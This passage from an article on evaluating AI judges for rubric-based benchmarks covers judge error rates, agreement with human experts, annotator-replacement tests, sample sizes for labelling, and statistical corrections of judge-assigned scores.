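Mukherjee and colleagues are more pessimistic about subjective rubrics. The average score of two judges already matched a human rater on task quality, but they conclude that no number of similar judges would do so on hallucinations or linguistic acceptability. They extrapolated from five judges by assuming that each added judge's gain is a constant fraction of the previous one, though the gains in their data shrink more slowly than that. If judges are equally good and equally correlated with each other, averaging their scores multiplies the correlation with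 human scores by the square root of the effective number of judges. By that formula, eight to ten judges would match one human rater on hallucinations, while even an unlimited panel would fall just short on linguistic acceptability.

Shared errors also make benchmark results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs, with votes from ten judges on each pair, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better answers. In up to 28% of samples, the result was significant when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent evidence but not when they counted each pair once.

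## Testing a judge before a benchmark relies on it

Meta-evaluation means testing a judge against reference labels. The argument for doing this before a benchmark relies on the judge has four premises:

1. A benchmark score depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity as well as on the graded model.
2. These error rates differ between judges, even with separate calls and reasoning.
3. Neither a judge's general ability nor its agreement with other judges reveals its error rates.
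4. The same judge's error rates change with the material.

If all four are true, a benchmark designer has to measure the judge's error rates on the benchmark's own criteria.

The first premise follows from the formula for the share of criteria marked met. Pan and colleagues' experiment supports the second, since their three judges still scored the same answers 12 points apart after separate calls and reasoning. On the third, Mixtral 8x22B agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-5 Chat did. Also, a disagreement rate of d between two judges shows only that their mean error rate is at least d/2. On the fourth, GPT-5.4 was strict on coding trajectories but permissive on research reports.

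A designer might still skip the test because only the ranking of models matters, because human labels are themselves open to dispute, because a very strong judge is available, or because labels cost too much.

### If only the ranking matters

Different judges often rank models in nearly the same order. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on 649 Chinese legal tasks, grading each expert-written criterion separately. The main judge was Qwen3.6-27B, and three other judges repeated the evaluation. Kendall's tau between the main judge's ranking and each of the others ranged from 0.974 to 0.987. The table shows the scores of six models, in percent, with one column for each judge.

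| Graded model | Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 67.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.4 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 46.6 |
| Saul 7B | 5.7 | 2.7 | 6.1 | −0.1 |

On average, Kimi K2.6 scored the 18 models 9 points lower than Qwen3.6-27B did, and DeepSeek-R1 scored them 13 points lower. Anyone who reads a score of 60% as a level of legal competence would therefore draw different conclusions depending on the judge.

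Some comparisons between models also change with the judge. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-5.2 by 3 points under the main judge and by 0.1 under Kimi K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is slightly behind GLM-5.1 under three judges and 3 points ahead under GPT-5. These changes barely affect tau, because the models' scores range from 6% to 75% and most pairs are far apart.

The main judge's ranking matched human rankings less closely. Three legal experts graded six of the models on 50 tasks, and tau between the judge and an expert averaged 0.80, which means that on average they ordered 1.5 of the 15 pairs of models differently. Some of this disagreement is noise, since 50 tasks is a small sample and two of the six models were practically tied on the full benchmark.

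*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement. Four judges used the examiners' official rubrics to mark 23 models from 0 to 10 on questions from Brazilian exams for future magistrates. Kendall's W was 0.984, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between the judges' rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Yet the top model, Gemini 3 Pro, received 6.45 from GPT-5.1 and 7.43 from itself. GPT-5.1 also ranked itself third, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which the other three judges ranked third.

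No human checked these marks, but Pires and colleagues did test the judges on answers that GPT-5.2 had written using the official rubrics. All four judges gave these answers almost full marks, with an average of 9.96. The judges evidently recognize an answer that contains everything in the rubric (sensitivity), but the test doesn't measure how often they accept an incomplete one. Pires and colleagues name human validation as the next step.

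The ranking is least reliable for models with similar scores. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) compared automatic evaluations with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a popular evaluation, tau with the human ranking was 0.869 over all models. For pairs less than 2 points apart, a typical improvement in published work, it was 0.196. Ignoring ties, the evaluation put about 93% of all pairs in the same order as the human voters, but only 60% of the close pairs.

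Some of this drop is inevitable, because models with similar scores are probably similar in quality, so their order in the human ranking is partly chance too. AlpacaEval's judge also picks the better of two answers instead of grading answers against criteria. Even so, the overall figure of 0.869 isn't enough reason to trust a lead of 2 points.

The less a judge agrees with the labels, the more it could distort a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge agrees with the labels at a rate r, its score for a model can be up to 1 − r too high or too low. In the worst case, it overrates one model and underrates another by that amount, so two models are sure to be ranked correctly only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95% agreement, that is 10 percentage points. Real judges usually err in similar ways on all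 models, as the roughly constant shift between the LEXRUBRIC judges suggests, but a designer can't know whether a particular judge does so without labels for more than one model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a 2025 paper on AI judges of search results, recommends measuring agreement on individual labels as well as on rankings.

### When people disagree about the labels

Human labels are an uncertain standard. Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, and a judge can't be expected to match labels that experts disagree on. A test therefore needs to compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

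For *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), two experts and three AI judges graded GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. The table shows each judge's average agreement with the two experts, and the experts' agreement with each other.

| Judge | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
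| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Second expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

A kappa of 0.6 between judge and experts is about as high as the kappa among the experts themselves, though it would look mediocre without that comparison. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the judge because it cost less than GPT-4.1 and agreed equally well with the experts. They needed the test to learn that o4-mini was good enough and that Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat worse. They also report that their judge–expert and expert–expert F1 scores were higher than those in OpenAI's test of the HealthBench judge. Some of a judge's apparent weakness on medical criteria may therefore come from the experts' labels.

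However, matching the experts' agreement with each other is an easier target than it seems. When two annotators split on a met/unmet criterion, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so every judge averages 50% on split criteria. Suppose two physicians agree on 77.5% of cases, and a judge matches them on 95% of those. Its average agreement with a physician is

0.775 × 0.95 + 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.85

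The judge seems to outperform the physicians by 7 points, although it contradicted both of them on 5% of the criteria where they clearly agreed. A designer should therefore report results separately for criteria where the physicians agreed and criteria where they split. The first group shows whether the judge makes plain mistakes, while the second mostly shows which side it tends to take.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined a related problem using three sets of human ratings from software engineering. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label by taking the median. A median is less noisy than an individual rating, so a judge that matches it well may seem better than the people who produced it.

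One set contains ratings of commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. On messages where six raters disagreed about how well the text explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's alpha with the median of their ratings was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with each other was 0.40. He et al. then compared each rater in turn with the median of the other five, which gave an alpha of 0.57. GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

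Even this comparison isn't always fair on disputed items. In a second set, three people rated summaries of code. GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 on summaries that all three had rated differently. But these summaries were selected because the raters disagreed, so the raters' agreement with each other was bound to be low. A test by He and colleagues put one of the raters in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater also appeared to lead, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. Under the same conditions, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

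Over all the code summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored below the human baseline. Its alpha for how completely the summaries covered Java code was 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the baseline. These were graded ratings, so the figures don't apply to met/unmet verdicts, but the problem with selecting disputed items still does.

### Can the judge replace an annotator?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with humans into a yes/no decision. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples, and the test then proceeds as follows:

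1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each example, find the share of the remaining annotators that the judge matches, and the share that the excluded annotator matches.
3. Count how often each of the two does at least as well as the other. The difference is the annotator's advantage.
4. Test whether this advantage is significantly smaller than a margin ε, which stands for the time and money that the judge saves.
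5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people label 100 criteria, and a test compares the judge with one of them by how often each matches the other two. When those two disagree, the judge and the annotator each match one of them and tie, so only criteria on which the two agree can separate the judge from the annotator. If only the annotator matches them on 6 of those criteria and only the judge does on 4, the annotator's advantage is 2 points. The judge wins with a margin of 10 points (p = 0.007 before correction) but not with a margin of 5 (p = 0.17), so the designer has to choose the margin before seeing the result.

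In nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with one of four prompting methods. That allows up to 24 attempts per dataset, and a designer who tries that many combinations of judge and prompt will sometimes pick one that passed by chance. Choosing the judge on one half of the labels and testing it on the other half avoids this.

The test requires the same people to label every example, which is often not possible for rubric benchmarks. HealthBench, for instance, spread its cases across 186 physicians. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws panels of human labels for each item, replaces one label in each panel with the judge's verdict, and checks whether agreement within the panels gets noticeably worse. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, AI judges passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

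A judge can pass such a test and still produce an inaccurate benchmark score. Suppose an annotator and a judge each contradict the other annotators on 10% of criteria. If half of the annotator's deviations raise the score and half lower it, they cancel out. But if all of the judge's deviations raise the score, it will be 10 points too high. The two do equally well on the test, so the designer still needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

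### Why a stronger judge doesn't remove the need

If a designer skips the labels and uses the most capable model available as the judge, the models being graded may be just as capable, because a benchmark is most interesting when it grades the newest models.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can then reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and the judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own answer. The judge answers 80 questions correctly. Models A and B answer the same 80 correctly, and A also gets 5 others right while B gets 15.

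| Model | Truly correct | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 95 | 85 |

On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, every correct answer counts against the model that gave it. B gave more correct answers to these questions, so it gets the lower score. The judge ranks the two models in the wrong order even though it is right on 80% of the questions.

This is less likely when the rubric contains the answer, as in Lin's exam study. The risk remains for criteria such as "identifies the correct diagnosis" if the rubric doesn't name the diagnosis.

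Newer judges also don't reliably agree better with people. He et al. compared Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the best judges from the original studies, which were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large. Each newer model agreed with the human labels better than the older judge did in at most four of nine comparisons. The newer models were given the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, which may have held the newer models back. A designer who swaps in a newer model without changing the prompt would run the same risk.

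A strong judge can still reduce the number of human labels a benchmark needs. A designer can label a small random sample by hand, measure the judge's average error on it, and subtract that error from the score the judge gives on the full benchmark. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the graded model, no such method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

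### How many labels a test needs

Labels take effort to produce. Annotators spent about 500 hours labelling 2,458 criteria for RuVerBench, or 12 minutes each, though they had to search long reports and trajectories. Testing the judge can still be cheap compared with building the benchmark. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on reference answers and rubrics for LEXRUBRIC, and $221 on the experts who checked the judge. That was probably too little to pay for careful reading, since with six answers per task and an average of 19 criteria, each expert earned about 1.3 cents per verdict.

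Labels from a stronger AI model are cheaper than human labels, but someone then has to test that model. In RubricEval, for example, the AI-made labels matched those of human annotators in 85% of the cases checked.

The number of labels depends mainly on how precisely the designer wants to know the specificity, because unmet criteria are usually the rarer kind. To estimate a rate c to within a margin e with 95% confidence, the designer needs about

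m = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / e²

unmet criteria. For an expected specificity of 0.85 and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025 = 196. Nobody knows in advance which criteria are unmet, so the designer has to label a random sample that is likely to contain enough of them. If 35% are unmet, that takes 560 labels. If only 17% are unmet, as on RuVerBench's coding trajectories, it takes about 1,150.

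Taking more answers from weak models would yield more unmet criteria. But weak models' failures may be easier to spot, in which case the judge would seem better at grading strong models than it is.

The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent. A judge's errors on the same answer are often correlated, for instance when it misreads the answer's main point. This reduces the effective sample size, just as correlated errors reduce the effective number of judges on a panel. With 10 criteria per answer and a correlation of 0.1 between the judge's errors on them, 560 labels are equivalent to about 295 independent ones (560 / 1.9). Labelling only two or three criteria per answer, across more answers, reduces this loss, but annotators then spend more of their time reading.

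### From the test to a corrected score

Suppose the designer has labelled 560 criteria, drawn at random from one model's results, and the judge has graded the same criteria.

| | Judge marks met | Judge marks unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: met | 342 | 22 | 364 |
| Reference label: unmet | 72 | 124 | 196 |
| Total | 414 | 146 | 560 |

The sensitivity is 342/364 = 0.94. The specificity is 124/196 = 0.63, much lower than the expected 0.85. Its margin of error, about 7 points, is also wider than planned, because a rate near 50% has a larger sampling error than one near 100% for the same sample size.

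On the full benchmark, the judge marks 74% of this model's criteria as met. Solving the formula for the share of criteria marked met for the true share π gives

π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.74 + 0.63 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.63 − 1) = 0.37 / 0.57 = 0.65

The judge's score is 9 points too high. If the judge gives a second model 60%, that model's corrected score is 0.23 / 0.57 = 0.40. The reported gap between the models is 14 points, but the true gap is about 25.

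Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and give a confidence interval for it. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + π²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of criteria the judge graded on the benchmark, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled criteria that are truly unmet and met. More judge verdicts reduce only the first term. The other two come from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and only more labels can reduce them.

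In the example, the margin is about 5 points even with unlimited judge verdicts. The same 560 labels also allow two other estimates:

| Estimate of the true share | Result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the labels that are met, ignoring the judge | 65% | ±4.0 points |
| Judge's full score minus its average error on the labelled criteria | 65% | ±3.3 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 65% | ±5.0 points |

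For this one model, the correction by sensitivity and specificity is less precise than ignoring the judge, because it discards the fact that 65% of a random sample of the model's criteria are truly met. Subtracting the average error, a method called prediction-powered inference, uses that fact and is the most precise of these methods. Weighting the judge's verdicts optimally would lower the margin slightly, to 3.1 points. The 560 labels plus the judge would then be about as informative as 910 labels alone, a factor of 1.6. That is below Dorner and colleagues' limit of two, even though this judge is right on 83% of criteria and the model meets only 65%.

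Correction by sensitivity and specificity needs no labels for the model whose score it corrects. A designer can measure the judge's error rates once, on answers from a few models, and use them to correct another model's score, even if that model meets a very different share of the criteria. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for the new model.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by s + c − 1, so it becomes unreliable when the judge is close to chance. If sensitivity (s) and specificity (c) add up to 1.1, the divisor is 0.1, and an error of 2 points in the judge's score becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected score. If they add up to exactly 1, no statistical method can correct the judge's score, and the designer needs a different judge or a better prompt.

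Error rates that differ between graded models are a more serious problem, because the corrected score doesn't show the difference. Suppose models A and B both truly meet 65% of their criteria, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.94 for both. The judge catches 76% of A's failures, which are obvious, but only 50% of B's, because B writes more persuasively. A test that pools equal numbers of answers from both models gives a specificity of 0.63.

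| Model | True share | Judge's score | Corrected with the pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 69.5% | 57% |
| B | 65% | 78.6% | 73% |

The judge wrongly puts B ahead by 9 points, and the correction increases this lead to 16 because it enlarges every difference between the models' scores, even one caused entirely by the judge.

Labeling answers from each model prevents this. Subtracting the average error works for A and B as long as the designer measures it separately for each, since the method doesn't assume fixed error rates. With many models, this takes a lot of labeling. As a compromise, the designer can label answers from a strong, a middling and a weak model, and from one in the judge's own family, and use pooled error rates only if the judge's specificity is similar for all of them.

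Error rates also vary between criteria. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) divide the material into groups by how confident the judge is, estimate the share of failures and the judge's error rates in each group, and combine the results. Within a group, their method fits the labelled and unlabelled verdicts together, but keeps the judge's error rates within a range that is plausible given the labels. This prevents absurd estimates from small samples, but introduces some bias if the true rates lie outside the range.

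Their average squared error was up to about 30% lower than the best alternative's when the material was grouped, and the gain was largest when labels were scarce. It was at most about 9% lower without groups. A better formula can therefore save some labels, but grouping the material sensibly seems to matter more.

### What to publish about the judge

The two-by-two table of verdicts and labels is the most useful thing a benchmark can publish about its judge. Readers can use it to calculate sensitivity, specificity, kappa and a corrected score, none of which they can calculate from a single agreement figure. A separate table for each graded model in the test would show whether the judge's error rates are similar enough to pool. PRBench, for example, tested its judges on answers from two models and then ranked 20, so its readers would want to know whether the judge had similar error rates on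 those two.

A benchmark should also publish:

- the judge's exact version, settings and prompt, and whether it graded criteria separately or in batches, since each of these can change the verdicts;
- every annotator's individual labels, as He and colleagues recommend, so that others can compare the judge with people and examine split criteria separately;
- how the designer chose the labelled criteria, and whether the same labels served to pick the judge or tune its prompt;
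- the judge's raw score and the corrected score for each model, with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

The interval matters most for the ranking. With a margin of error of 3 to 5 points per model, many published leads of 1 or 2 points would be too small to show which model is better.

### When to test again

The designer needs to repeat the test after replacing the judge, updating it, or changing its prompt. This doesn't require new labels, because the designer can run the changed judge on the old answers and compare its verdicts with the existing labels. If the labels are public, developers may have trained the new judge on them, so it helps to keep some private.

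Revised criteria need new labels, because the old labels were based on the old criteria. New labels are also needed when the judge will grade new models whose answers differ noticeably from those in the test, for instance because they are much longer or contain subtler mistakes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about models trained specifically as judges.

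Such a retest can be smaller than the original test because it only has to detect a clear decline. If the judge's specificity was 0.85, about 113 unmet criteria give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.75. If 35% of criteria are unmet, getting 113 of them takes about 320 labels on the new model's answers.
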